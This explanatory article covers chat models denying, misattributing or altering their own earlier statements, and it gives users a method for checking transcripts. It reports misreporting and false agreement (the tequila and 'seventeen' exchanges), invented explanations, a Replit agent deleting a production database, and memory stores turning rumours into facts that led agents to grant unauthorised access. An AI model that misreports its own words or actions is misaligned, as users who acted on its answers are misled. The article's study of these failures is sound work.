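# When AI Models Deny What They Said Earlier, and What This Does to Users' Memory

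## What it means for a model to deny what it said

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes misreport what they said earlier in a conversation. A user writes "you told me X", and the model answers that it never said so, that it meant something else, or that the user said it. In other cases, the model is right and the user is mistaken. The difference matters to anyone who has acted on a chatbot's answer, and a confident contradiction could also make a person doubt an accurate memory. Examples date back to 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

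A user who worked on AI safety asked ChatGPT for a drink with beets in it, and later posted the whole conversation online. ChatGPT suggested a beet margarita. The user wanted no alcohol, so it replaced the tequila with orange juice because, it said, the two are similarly sweet. When the user asked whether tequila is sweet, ChatGPT answered that it typically is not. The user pointed out the contradiction, and ChatGPT replied that tequila can still sweeten a drink because it has a "relatively high sugar content". The user objected that tequila contains no sugar. ChatGPT agreed, but repeated in the same reply that the sugar content is relatively high. In its next reply it wrote that it "was not referring to the sweetness that comes from sugar", although two replies earlier it had said that the sugar in the tequila balanced the lime juice. When the user quoted the phrase about sugar content,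 ChatGPT answered that in saying this, "I was not suggesting that tequila contains sugar."

There are two disputes here, one about tequila and one about what ChatGPT had written. The first is less clear-cut than it looks, since plenty of websites do describe tequila as sweet. Anyone can settle the second by scrolling up. But ChatGPT accepted that it had written the phrase and denied only its plain meaning, which is harder to classify than a flat "I never said that". The user had sent only eleven messages by then, so the model probably still had access to the earlier text.

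A voice exchange from September 2026 drew the same complaint. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral clip in which a content creator called "Husk" asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three. It spelled the word out correctly, with all four e's, and again counted three. When Husk objected, it replied, "I said three e's. And it's three." After several more rounds it said "Alright", but when Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, it said no, the answer was still three.

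The voice stuck to a wrong count that the spelling contradicts, but it reported its own earlier answer accurately. Its one clear misstatement about itself was that its underlying model was GPT-6. According to an OpenAI employee whom Landymore cites, the speaker was an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand a question to a more powerful model but had not done so in this case. Husk asked why a user's pushback would not trigger the handover, and the employee called that a good point.

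OpenAI designed the voice model to keep the conversation going and to pass questions that need a web search or deeper reasoning to another model, which at launch was GPT-5.5 (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). A listener therefore hears one speaker where two models may have contributed, and the "you" in "you told me" can refer to both. Husk had asked GPT-Live-1 the same question when it came out in July, and Gizmodo reported that it answered two. The July answer of two and the September answer of three are inconsistent, but they came from separate conversations, so neither is a denial of the other.

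### How a chat model gets its past

Each message from the user or the model is a *turn*, and the full stored record of the turns is the *transcript*. A person who hears "you told me X" can try to remember saying it, but a chat model has no separate memory of having spoken. It has only the text that software sends it, which it continues.

Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to its Claude models as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes that company's text requests the same way. On the first turn, the software sends the user's message with the label "user" and stores the model's reply with the label "assistant". On the second turn, it sends the first message, the reply and the new message together. By the user's twentieth message, it is sending 39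 pieces of text, and the model processes all of them to write the fortieth.

When a user says "you told me X", the model's evidence is whatever text appears under the "assistant" label, but that label does not prove that the model wrote it. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can supply synthetic assistant turns that Claude never produced. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a knock-knock joke in which the developer writes the assistant's line, "Who's there?". A model that receives this history has no grounds for denying that it wrote the line, though it did not. In disputes with users, the opposite case is more common. The software leaves a turn out or replaces older turns with a summary (*compaction*), and the model can no longer see words that it did produce.

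Both companies can now store the conversation history for the developer. OpenAI lets a developer store a conversation under an identifier, or link each reply to the one before it. Anthropic is testing message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. With these services, the model still works from the text of the conversation, and OpenAI still bills the developer for all the earlier input in a chain of linked replies.

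A model's *context window* is the most text it can take in when it writes a reply, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's count includes the reply and any hidden reasoning before it.

The *harness* is the software that assembles what the model receives. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) uses the word for everything that surrounds the model in a running agent, including the prompts, the tools and the policies on what goes into the context. The harness matters in disputes about who said what because it determines which turns the model receives and labels the speaker of each. The same model in two products can therefore have very different access to the same conversation.

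In voice products, it is harder to establish what was said, because people talk over each other and speech does not arrive in turns. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how ChatGPT Voice handles this. Audio streams into and out of the voice model continuously, while a server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer whose turn it is to speak and divides the stream into messages. The wording, timing and even the speaker of the newest message can change as more speech arrives. The system keeps an authoritative record of what was said, but the app displays a separate, speculative view, so a user who reads the screen during a call may see text that later changes.

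In the tequila conversation, ChatGPT offered explanations of what it had meant by "relatively high sugar content". It could read the phrase in the transcript, but the transcript contained no record of any intention behind it. ChatGPT most likely composed the explanations on the spot to fit the words and the user's objection, much as it would have explained a phrase written by someone else.

### Four outcomes when a user says "you told me X"

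*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) applies LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy threats in the design of a software system, to a chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policy and their own employment data. In one scenario, the chatbot tells an employee that a holiday has been approved and later denies having said so. The scenario is hypothetical, but such a denial would matter to an employee who had already bought tickets.

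Suppose the employee writes, "You told me my holiday was approved." The chatbot may or may not have said this, and in either case it can accept or reject the claim.

| | The model accepts the claim | The model rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The transcript shows that the model said it** | Acknowledgement | Denial |
| **The transcript shows that the model did not say it** | False agreement | Correct rejection |

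*Denial* here means a model's assertion that it did not say something the transcript shows it said. *False agreement* is the opposite error, in which a model accepts that it said something it did not. It is easier to miss because the user has no reason to complain. For example, an employee who misremembers a chatbot approving something will be satisfied, but still mistaken, if the chatbot confirms it. Developers need to track both errors together, because they could eliminate denials by making a model accept every claim about its past, which would increase false agreement.

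There is some indirect evidence that models give weight to words that others attribute to them. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented models with an argument against their answer, either anonymously or with a clause saying that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session. The clause made all seven models change their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Because the study measured changed answers, it does not show how often models falsely agree that they said something. It does suggest that saying "you said this yourself" can help persuade a model, and a model often cannot check a claim about an earlier session.

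A model can also say that it cannot see the earlier conversation. This neither accepts nor rejects the user's claim about what it said, and it is the accurate reply if the text is missing.

*Misattribution* is an error about who said something. A model might write, "You told me that your holiday was approved", when the model itself first said so. Misattribution often comes with a denial, as in "I didn't say that, you did", but it can occur without any dispute, for instance when a model presents the user's suggestion as its own.

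An openly acknowledged change of answer belongs in none of these categories. "I told you that your holiday was approved, and that was a mistake; the request is still pending" may be bad news, but it describes the conversation accurately, and the employee has no reason to doubt having read the first message. ChatGPT's reply in the tequila exchange falls somewhere between acknowledgement and denial. It could have acknowledged the change by writing that it had said tequila was high in sugar and that this was wrong.

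### The dispute over "gaslighting"

The user who posted the 2022 conversation asked whether ChatGPT was gaslighting, and people still use the word. *Notes from Bing Chat*, by the software developer Willison (2024), applies it to the chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023. The word comes from the 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a husband persuades his wife not to trust her own perception that the lamps are dimming, to hide what he is doing in the apartment above. People use it for chatbots because the situations are superficially similar, in that someone saw something and is confidently told that they did not.

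The objection to calling this gaslighting is that the husband has a purpose. Merriam-Webster, which made "gaslighting" its word of the year for 2022, defines it as psychological manipulation, usually over an extended period. In *Can AI Gaslight You?*, the psychoanalyst Stern (2023) lists its components as a need to control, an act of manipulation and a power dynamic. The tequila conversation demonstrates none of them. Its author only guessed that training had taught the model to avoid admissions that users would dislike. Stern does not apply the term strictly either. Stern finds gaslighting behaviour, without an abusive relationship, in the two-hour conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that he did not love his wife, and later writes that there have already been cases of AI gaslighting people. The passages that Stern quotes contain no denial of an earlier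 statement, so the word fits the narrower problem only loosely.

In *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, Kirk-Giannini makes a philosophical argument that gaslighting does not require intent. He defines it by the dilemma of the victim, who must either believe the other person and conclude that something is seriously wrong with their own judgement, or disbelieve them and damage the relationship. His example is a woman whose colleagues dismiss her account of sexual harassment at work. They may not be manipulating her at all, but they still put her in this dilemma and threaten her confidence in what she knows.

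Kirk-Giannini is writing about people. If the account extends to chatbots, intent is irrelevant, but it matters how hard the dilemma is for the user. Most users can easily refuse to believe a chatbot by closing the window or scrolling up. Refusing is harder for someone who depends on the chatbot for companionship or an employee whose chatbot represents the company, and harder still when there is no transcript to consult. On this view, some denials would count as gaslighting and most would not, depending on the user's circumstances rather than on the model.

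Researchers also use "gaslighting" for what users do to models. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) applies it to users who falsely tell a model that its correct answer about a video is wrong. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 23.7% for Qwen3-VL, and from 66.9% to 61.0% for Gemini-3-Pro. These figures measure changes of answer under pressure, not whether the models would later misreport their first answers. Willison notes that the journalist Benj Edwards argued in 2023 for calling chatbots' inventions "confabulation", a term from psychology for false accounts given with no intent to deceive. "Denial" is plainer than either word, and it doesn't imply a reason why the model denied what it said.

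### When the user is the one who misremembers

Kirk-Giannini advises anyone about to contradict another person's account to ask who is better placed to know. In a dispute over what was said in a chat, the model can be better placed than the user if the full history is in its context window, since the user may be relying on memory.

That memory is fallible, and one experiment has tested a closely related form of it. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think up solutions to set problems and then write a sentence on each one, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later the participants had to say where each idea and each sentence had come from. They did worst when the work was mixed. Compared with ideas that a participant had both thought up and written up alone, the odds of naming an idea's source correctly were 95% lower if the idea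 came from the chatbot and the participant wrote the sentence, and 86% lower if it was the other way round. (These are reductions in odds, so they do not mean 95% fewer correct answers.)

Remembering what a chatbot asserted ten minutes ago may well be easier than remembering who came up with an idea a week ago. But the same kind of confusion could lead a user to say "you told me" sincerely and be wrong. The participants also overestimated their own accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. A user's certainty is therefore weak evidence that the model said something, and a model that answers "I did not say that" may be correct.

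## Checking the record and classifying the dispute

A user's certainty does not settle what a model said, and neither does the model's. The transcript usually does, and checking it takes six steps:

1. Stop questioning the model, and do not edit a message or regenerate a reply.
2. Save the conversation as it stands.
3. Find the original statement. Search for a number, a name or another distinctive word, since the user may remember the sense of a sentence but not its wording.
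4. Find the later message that denies or restates it.
5. Copy both passages with the sentences around them. Note the speaker of each, its place in the conversation and, if the product shows them, the time and the model.
6. Compare the speakers, then the content.

Small differences in wording can change how a dispute is classified. Suppose a user writes, "You told me the ticket was refundable", when the model had written that it was refundable until Friday. The user has remembered the statement without its condition. The model would be right to reply, "I said it was refundable until Friday", but "I never mentioned refunds" would be a denial of what it wrote. Software can check an exact quotation, but someone still has to judge whether a paraphrase is fair.

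An investigator with access to the software's logs can identify each message more exactly. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, cites messages from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by line number in the session log and by time, to the second. For one message, in which the model admitted to making things up, the audit also gives a unique identifier. Anyone with the log can use these details to find the same messages.

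### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the model why it got the conversation wrong may not help. Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a bad idea. Goedecke was responding to a viral story about a coding agent from the company Replit that had reportedly deleted a production database. The user then asked the agent to write an apology letter to Replit's support staff, which would not help anyone find out what happened to the database.

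Further questions also change the evidence, because each accusation becomes part of the text the model works from. Models often agree with users who push back, so an admission after the fifth accusation may be false.

Models can give false accounts of their own words even without pressure. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in a model's answer with another word while the model was still writing. Each of 19 models went through 10,100 trials, and three language models classified the replies. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies identified the substitution. Replies that commented on the odd word typically gave an innocent but false explanation. Qwen2.5-14B, answering a question about the English alphabet, wrote "There are 26 letters in doormat" and suggested the user had made a typo. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for a stray "Rowboat" and claimed it had meant to write "That's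 all!"

Nobody tampers with ordinary chats in this way, and the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. But both replies resemble what users complain about. In one, the model blamed the user for a word in its own output, and in the other, it apologised for a mistake it had not made.

Models may have some access to their earlier processing. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an unlikely word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had intended it. Models typically answered, correctly, that they had not. When the researchers also inserted a representation of the word into the model's earlier internal activity, the model said it had intended the word. So a model's report of what it meant may be more than a guess from the visible text, but it can still be false, and a user reading the chat cannot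 tell whether it is.

A thoughtful confession is no better as a sign of reliability. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three short exam answers by students aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked which student had written which. Lee then revealed each writer's age and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. It used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations and opened 108 by thanking the user. It was also the least accurate model when it saw the answers without any background, matching 23% correctly, where guessing would give 33%, with an average stated confidence of 88%.

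Lee used only three texts and counted words instead of judging what each explanation meant. The models also started every session afresh, so they could not learn from their explanations. Still, the study does not support the idea that a model which explains its mistakes well makes fewer of them. Confidence rose with accuracy in only one of the six models, and only slightly.

Researchers disagree about how much such explanations are worth. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that they are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection and notes that they can vary when the same model receives the same input twice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable. It tested whether a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some explanations were still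 highly misleading. In a dilemma about pedestrians, one model acted against its own stated reasons once the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

A model's explanation can suggest where to look. If a model writes that the start of the chat is missing from its context, a developer can check the log. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 made three unsupported claims about the author's own research, in the same tone as its correct figures. Its eventual admission was correct, but the author knew this from checking the source documents.

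### What can make the record misleading

The visible conversation may differ from the one the user remembers. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, users can edit any of their messages, retry any reply, or branch into a new chat from an earlier point. After a retry, the screen shows the new reply, and the user can return to the old one with a pair of arrows if the app displays them. If the user remembers the old reply and the model has only the new one, both accounts can be accurate.

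The arrows are sometimes missing. *Urgent regression* (2026), a 21 August forum post, reports that they disappeared after a page reload, for both edited messages and regenerated replies. In the thread *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, a user describes losing access to the original version of a conversation after editing a message. The counter beside some messages still read "6/6", but the controls no longer worked. Replying to a similar complaint in *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT*, Mark G. said the controls appeared on desktop but not in the mobile app. These user reports may describe a temporary fault, but they are a good reason to open the chat on a computer before concluding that a reply never existed.

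A browser's search can also miss parts of a long conversation that have not yet loaded. ChatGPT's web version now loads long conversations in smaller sections, according to the 21 August entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Temporary chats do not appear in the history unless the user saves them. A shared snapshot of a chat with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, leaves out the agent's tool calls and the output of its commands.

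The safest course is to copy or screenshot the disputed passages at once, then request a full export. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says an export can take up to seven days to arrive. If the user requested it through ChatGPT's settings, the download link expires 24 hours after it arrives. The export includes a searchable viewer and the conversations as JSON, a structured data format. One user in the thread about lost versions writes that the JSON file should contain the whole tree of prompts and replies, including versions no longer shown on screen. OpenAI does not promise this, and an export cannot recover chats the user has deleted.

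Employees can't export their own chats from OpenAI's Business and Enterprise workspaces, so they have to ask the workspace owner. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, members can export their own chats only if an owner has turned the setting on. The export leaves out the contents of uploaded files, so anyone disputing what a model said about a document also needs a copy of the document.

A voice transcript is weaker evidence than a typed one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* cautions that voice transcripts "are not verbatim records". They can differ from what the user or the model said, particularly in a noisy room or a fast exchange with interruptions. A missing "not" could be a transcription error rather than the model's mistake. OpenAI keeps the audio for 30 days with the Live and Advanced voice options, so it can be compared with the transcript only during that time. With the Standard option,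 OpenAI deletes the audio after transcription unless the user has chosen to share it for training.

Dictation, by contrast, turns speech into text that the user can edit before sending, according to OpenAI's *Voice Dictation*. The text they send is the message, even if they said something else aloud.

The model behind the replies can change too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may continue with another available model when a user reaches a limit on its more thorough "Thinking" settings, so it helps to note which model wrote each disputed reply.

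### When the model restates something wrongly

Some errors involve no denial. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes two ways a model can introduce a false version of a conversation's past into the conversation itself. In *utterance effacement*, the model restates the user's words with an altered meaning and presents the result as faithful. In Bensen's invented example, a user writes, "I absolutely do not want to get back into specs," and the model answers, "You want to dig into the specs again." In *genitive dissociation*, the model loses track of having written something.

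The real example comes from a frustrating coding session Bensen had. Bensen wrote that in some better future "we will build back into the framework and unify it", but that the priority today was to escape from a loop. The model replied, "Got it. That's the right call today", and offered an escape plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". On Bensen's reading, the model had cancelled a unification that Bensen had only postponed. The reply sounded like agreement, so little in it prompted a correction. If the mistake enters a summary of the session, it can carry over into the next session.

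The model may have made the milder point that today's plan would not depend on unifying anything later. The phrase comes from a list of things the plan would leave out, between "No abstractions" and "no more chasing invisible control flow". Bensen is the authority on what the user's message meant, but not on what the reply meant.

The example of lost authorship is from a long session in which Bensen and a model wrote a document together. Bensen asked, "are we really sneaking a different section into methodology?" The model answered that "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section". Bensen points out that the text was joint work. The model's answer omitted its own part in the writing just as the question of responsibility came up, but it did not credit Bensen with text that the model had written alone.

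One pronoun is weak evidence that a model has lost track of what it wrote. Users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code have reported clearer cases. Bensen suspects that the error is more common than it looks, because a model that loses track and then recovers leaves no sign in the transcript, though this also means that nobody can confirm those cases from a transcript.

Bensen then tested whether other models would notice the reversed meaning in the coding exchange. In 40 scripted sessions, models from five developers and, by Bensen's count, ten families read the exchange as raters in a study of interaction quality. No model identified the reversal unaided. In 16 sessions the model reported a different problem, such as the assistant delivering no plan or asking too few questions. One model remarked on the human's colloquial language and suggested that the human might have had different training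 data.

The script then asked increasingly specific questions. In 11 sessions the model found the two conflicting passages without being pointed to them directly. In 21 it needed a prompt drawing attention to the specific clauses, and in the remaining eight it did not fully locate them during the questioning. Claude Opus found them without a pointer in all three of its sessions, while GPT-4o did so in none of its nine. An appendix describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifying the problem in a single step, apparently in one of ten earlier sessions that Bensen ran by hand. The result of zero therefore applies only to the scripted sessions.

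The result comes from one exchange, and Bensen alone judged the models' answers. Bensen also reworded the prompts partway through, after the first sessions had all produced poor results. A model that called the reply acceptable was counted as missing the reversal, although that answer is defensible on the milder reading. Bensen did not test the lost-authorship example because its background was spread over too many turns. The models are also dated. The test included GPT-5.2, and ChatGPT now offers GPT-6.2.

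Bensen also asked the models what had caused the error. Many gave similar answers, saying that the user's frustration had drawn attention away from the plan for later, and Bensen treats this agreement as support for the explanation. But by then the script had either led the models to the reversal or told them about it, and they were explaining a reply after the fact from its text alone.

The test is more useful as a guide to asking another model for a second opinion. If a user pastes in a whole conversation and asks whether anything went wrong, the model may miss a change in meaning. Quoting the two passages side by side and asking whether they mean the same thing should work better, since the models found the conflict in 32 of the 40 sessions when given some help.

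Models sometimes restate things the user never said. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for models that agree with users too readily, fails a model that invents, intensifies or replaces what the user disclosed. In one of its examples, the model reassures an anxious user by saying "you told me" about asking someone called Elena about freelancing. The user had not mentioned any such conversation. The rest of the advice was sound, so a user could easily have accepted the invented detail.

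### From transcript to verdict

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about moving out of a flat. In message 3 the tenant pastes a clause from the lease, and in message 4 the model writes, "Your lease requires two months' notice." In message 7 the tenant writes, "I'll email the landlord on Friday, then", and the model replies, "Good. Keep a copy." In message 12 the model writes, "As you said, one month's notice is enough."

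The tenant objects, "You told me two months, and you told me that email was fine." The model answers, "I never said two months. One month was your figure. I didn't say that email was fine, either."

The tenant stops there, saves the chat and checks that there are no other versions of the messages. The model's objection contains two claims, which the tenant has to judge separately. A search for "month" finds "two months" in message 4, under the model's name, so the model's "I never said two months" is a denial. "One month" first appears in message 12. The tenant never wrote it, and the pasted clause gives two months, so the model's claim that it was the tenant's figure is a misattribution.

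A search for "email" leads to message 7, which the tenant wrote. The model answered "Good", but it never stated that email was a valid way to give notice. The model is right on this claim, though the tenant understandably remembered "Good" as "email was fine". A more helpful reply would have mentioned that the model had not objected to the email.

| Verdict | What the record shows | Next step |
|---|---|---|
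| Denial | The model made the statement and later denied making it | Find out whether the model still had the original text when it denied it |
| Misattribution | The model assigned a statement to the wrong speaker | Correct the speaker in any notes or summary that repeats the error |
| Altered restatement | The speaker is right, but the meaning has changed | Restate the original and recheck any later reply that relied on the altered version |
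| False agreement | The model accepted a statement that it had not made | Disregard the confirmation and check the facts elsewhere |
| The user was wrong | The model did not make the statement and correctly rejected the claim | Drop the claim and review any decision that relied on it |
| Unsettled | The passage is missing, or the record is unreliable | Look for other versions, an export or audio, and leave the question open if none turns up |

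The tenant now knows who said what, but not whether an email counts as notice. The chatbot never answered that question, so the tenant should check the lease or ask the landlord before Friday.

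## Causes when the model's copy of the conversation is incomplete

When a transcript shows that a model denied its own words, the next step is to find out whether the model still had those words when it answered. The transcript alone is not enough to determine this, because the harness may have dropped, shortened or replaced the passage before sending the conversation to the model.

### Old turns that no longer fit

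The simplest failure is *truncation*, where the harness drops the oldest turns so that the rest fit into the context window. Suppose the chatbot that answers employees' questions runs on a small model, and its instructions, the new message and the reply leave 6,000 tokens for history. If an exchange (one message and its reply) takes 500 tokens, 12 exchanges fit. In exchange 3 the chatbot writes, "Your holiday is approved." When the employee sends a fifteenth message, the harness includes exchanges 3 to 14, so the chatbot can still read its statement. With the sixteenth message, the harness includes only exchanges 4 to 15, and the statement is missing. If the employee asks about the holiday in both messages, the chatbot could answer correctly the first time and deny its statement the second, with nothing on the screen to explain the difference.

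Real exchanges vary in length, so counting messages only roughly shows what the model has lost. If the employee pastes in a 3,000-token policy document, it displaces six ordinary exchanges. A statement can also remain available to the model after its original message is dropped, if a later message repeats it.

Developers who use OpenAI's models can choose what happens when a conversation exceeds the model's limit. According to *Cancel a response*, a page of OpenAI's technical reference, the request fails with an error by default, while the "auto" setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation. On some models, "auto" starts dropping items before the conversation reaches the limit, because the system reserves room for the longest reply the model could write, even if the developer has asked for a short one. This may explain the complaint in *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*,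 a forum post by a developer who found that "auto" cut anything above about 75,000 tokens to around 72,000, far below the models' limits.

According to Anthropic's *Context windows* guide, in a version from the time of Claude 4.6, Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 return an error instead of silently truncating a conversation that is too long. But the error goes to the developer, who may then trim the history and resend it. According to the same guide, chat interfaces can also use a rolling "first in, first out" window, which works like the holiday example.

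Truncation is an unlikely cause in a short text chat with a leading product. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, enough for 2,000 exchanges of 500 tokens. Truncation is more plausible in a chat full of long documents, or in a company's own chatbot, where the developer may send only the last few turns to the model to save money.

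### Why "I did not say that" goes too far

A model that has only part of the conversation can justify "I cannot see that", but not "I did not say that".

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that users who write "you told me" are right in 70 of 100 disputes, that the disputed statement is equally likely to come from any of 15 exchanges, and that the model can see only the last 12. The model will not find the statement in the 30 disputes where the user is mistaken, or in another 14 (a fifth of 70) where the statement was in the three missing exchanges. If it denies the statement in all 44, it is wrong in 14 of them, or about one in three. If the user correctly adds that the statement came at the start of the conversation, the visible text is no evidence either way, and the chance that the user is right stays at 70%.

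To reason this way, a model needs some indication that part of the conversation is missing. When the harness drops turns from the beginning, the rest is still continuous and may contain no notice of the cut. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive a running count of the tokens they have left, but the count doesn't show whether earlier turns were removed. Models also plausibly learn from mostly complete conversations, in which a missing sentence usually does mean that nobody said it. This would explain the confident denials, but it is an untested guess about training.

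### Summaries in place of the original words

Compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, so the model no longer has the exact wording. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the process for developers, as of May 2026. When the input passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default), Claude summarizes the conversation so far. The system stores the summary in a "compaction block" and continues the reply from there. On later requests, it drops everything before the block, so the model works only from the summary and what came after it.

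The standard instruction is to write down anything that would help Claude continue the task, including "the state, next steps, learnings". It does not require exact wording or a record of who said what. Developers can replace it with their own. Suppose the conversation about the lease had been long enough for compaction, and the summary read, "Tenant is moving out and will email the landlord on Friday. Notice period: one month." The two months in message 4 would be lost. The model could then argue from the wrong figure, with no way to tell that it had introduced that figure itself.

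A developer can read Anthropic's summary and compare it with the original turns. OpenAI's compaction instead produces an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so a developer can tell from the log that compaction took place but not what the item preserved. The shortened history can also include some of the original items, and a developer can check whether the disputed message is among them.

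In Claude's own apps, users on paid plans who have code execution turned on get similar summaries when a chat nears the limit. Anthropic writes that they may notice Claude "organizing its thoughts." Claude can still refer to the full chat history, but the help page does not explain when it does. Either way, the user can scroll up to the original message, which makes a denial look more brazen than it is.

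Text that a model writes before its answer, often labelled "thinking", can also be missing from its copy of the conversation. At the time of Claude 4.6, the developer interface automatically removed thinking from earlier turns. With some of OpenAI's models, developers can choose to pass on the available reasoning from earlier turns. If an app displays the thinking, a user might read in it that a refund takes five days and ask about this later. The model may no longer have that text, which it wrote but never included in its answer.

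### Searches that miss the passage

Some products keep old conversations or documents outside the context window and load only the passages that seem relevant, a method called *retrieval*. Typically, the software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the user's new message, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the message's.

Such a search is better at finding the right topic than the right claim. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) used a common model for this kind of search to score how close other sentences were to "Alice's clearance is admin". A paraphrase scored 0.90, a version with "probably" 0.91, and an unrelated sentence 0.52. A sentence giving Alice the lower clearance of "viewer" scored 0.86, and a flat negation 0.78. Similarly, a search for "you told me two months" could return a passage about one month's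 notice and miss the one the user meant.

The software may also not search past chats at all. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats, and it searches the user's history only when this is likely to improve the answer. If a project uses project-only memory, chats inside it cannot draw on chats outside it, or vice versa. When a user writes "last week you told me", the model may therefore have received nothing from last week.

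ChatGPT sometimes lists "Sources" below a reply, such as a past chat or a saved memory. If the disputed chat is listed, ChatGPT used it, though perhaps not the right passage. OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, so ChatGPT may also have used a chat that isn't listed.

### Memory stores that rewrite what was said

Other products store short "facts" that a model has extracted from the conversation, instead of the conversation itself. This can give a later model a different account of what the user said. Kwon tested this with two such products, mem0 and LangMem, and an AI agent that decided whether a fictional employee called Alice could access files. Alice's real clearance was "viewer", the lowest of four levels. In one test, someone complained about the coffee machine and added, "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon". mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around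 June 19, 2026." Kwon tried five versions of the remark, and both products recorded every one as fact.

Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but the five versions are just casual, and none contains "probably" or "I think". Tests of a third product, Zep, give better evidence about real hedges. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a flat fact for 11 of 12 people, but did not do this with "probably" for any of them. In another test, on hedged rumours, the agent wrongly granted 45% of requests when the extracting model had its normal instructions, and 10% when Kwon told that model to keep any hedge. So these systems seem to turn rumours into facts, but the evidence on milder hedges is mixed.

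A correction in the same session helped. Kwon wrote longer conversations in which someone mentioned Alice's promotion early on and then changed the subject. If someone later mentioned that Alice had lost the admin role, mem0 and LangMem both recorded the change, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. Otherwise, both kept the promotion as a current fact. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem, including every request above Alice's real clearance. Because the products received no correction in this second condition, the experiment does not show what they would do if a user corrected the fact in a later chat.

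Kwon also tested a label warning the agent that the stored record was unverified. Without the label, all five models wrongly granted 72% of requests, a figure that depends on Kwon's mix of requests. The label cut the rate to between 28% for Llama 3.1 70B and 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Kwon put the clearance directly into the agent's instructions instead of storing it in mem0, the label worked best on Sonnet, whose rate fell from 77% to 18%, and had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. How well the label works on a given model may therefore depend on the setting.

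The agent was given a stronger warning that the record was unreliable and told to refer any decision that depended on it to someone else. Wrong grants fell to zero in all five models. But the models referred every request, as instructed, even when the record was correct, so they were not telling good records from bad ones. When Kwon gave three of the models a reliable staff directory to check against, they decided every request correctly.

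The wording of a record mattered more than its source. "Alice's clearance is admin" led all five models to grant 81% of requests wrongly, and adding a fake reference to the "system of record" made no difference. With "probably", the two Claude models wrongly granted none, and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. Four of the five models treated "reportedly" exactly like a plain statement. When the record gave Alice too low a clearance, the three models that Kwon tested wrongly refused every request, so the errors were not just a bias towards granting access. These were fairly old models. The newer GPT-5.4 was much better at discounting rumours, and wrongly granted an average of 5% of requests across three such wordings.

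One smaller test comes closer to a dispute about a model's past. Kwon told models "You concluded the answer is", followed by a wrong number, and gave them nothing to recompute the answer from. Sonnet and Llama repeated the number every time, Qwen in 75% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini in half. The models had to give the answer, not say whether they had reached it before, so this isn't quite false agreement. But it suggests that a false note about what a model concluded can be enough for the model to adopt that conclusion as its answer.

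Kwon invented all of these scenarios, so the rates do not tell us how often ordinary products make such errors. The study also did not look at chatbots arguing with users, but these errors could lead to disputes. For example, a user mentions a rumour that Alice is an admin, and weeks later the chatbot writes, "You told me that Alice is an admin." The saved memory agrees with the chatbot, so the user needs the original chat to show that it was only a rumour. ChatGPT can keep a saved memory after the chat it came from is deleted, so a user who deletes the chat may delete the only evidence that the memory is wrong. In such a dispute, it helps to compare the saved memory with the original message before deleting either. ChatGPT's memory summary is less useful for this because it leaves out some of what ChatGPT can draw on.

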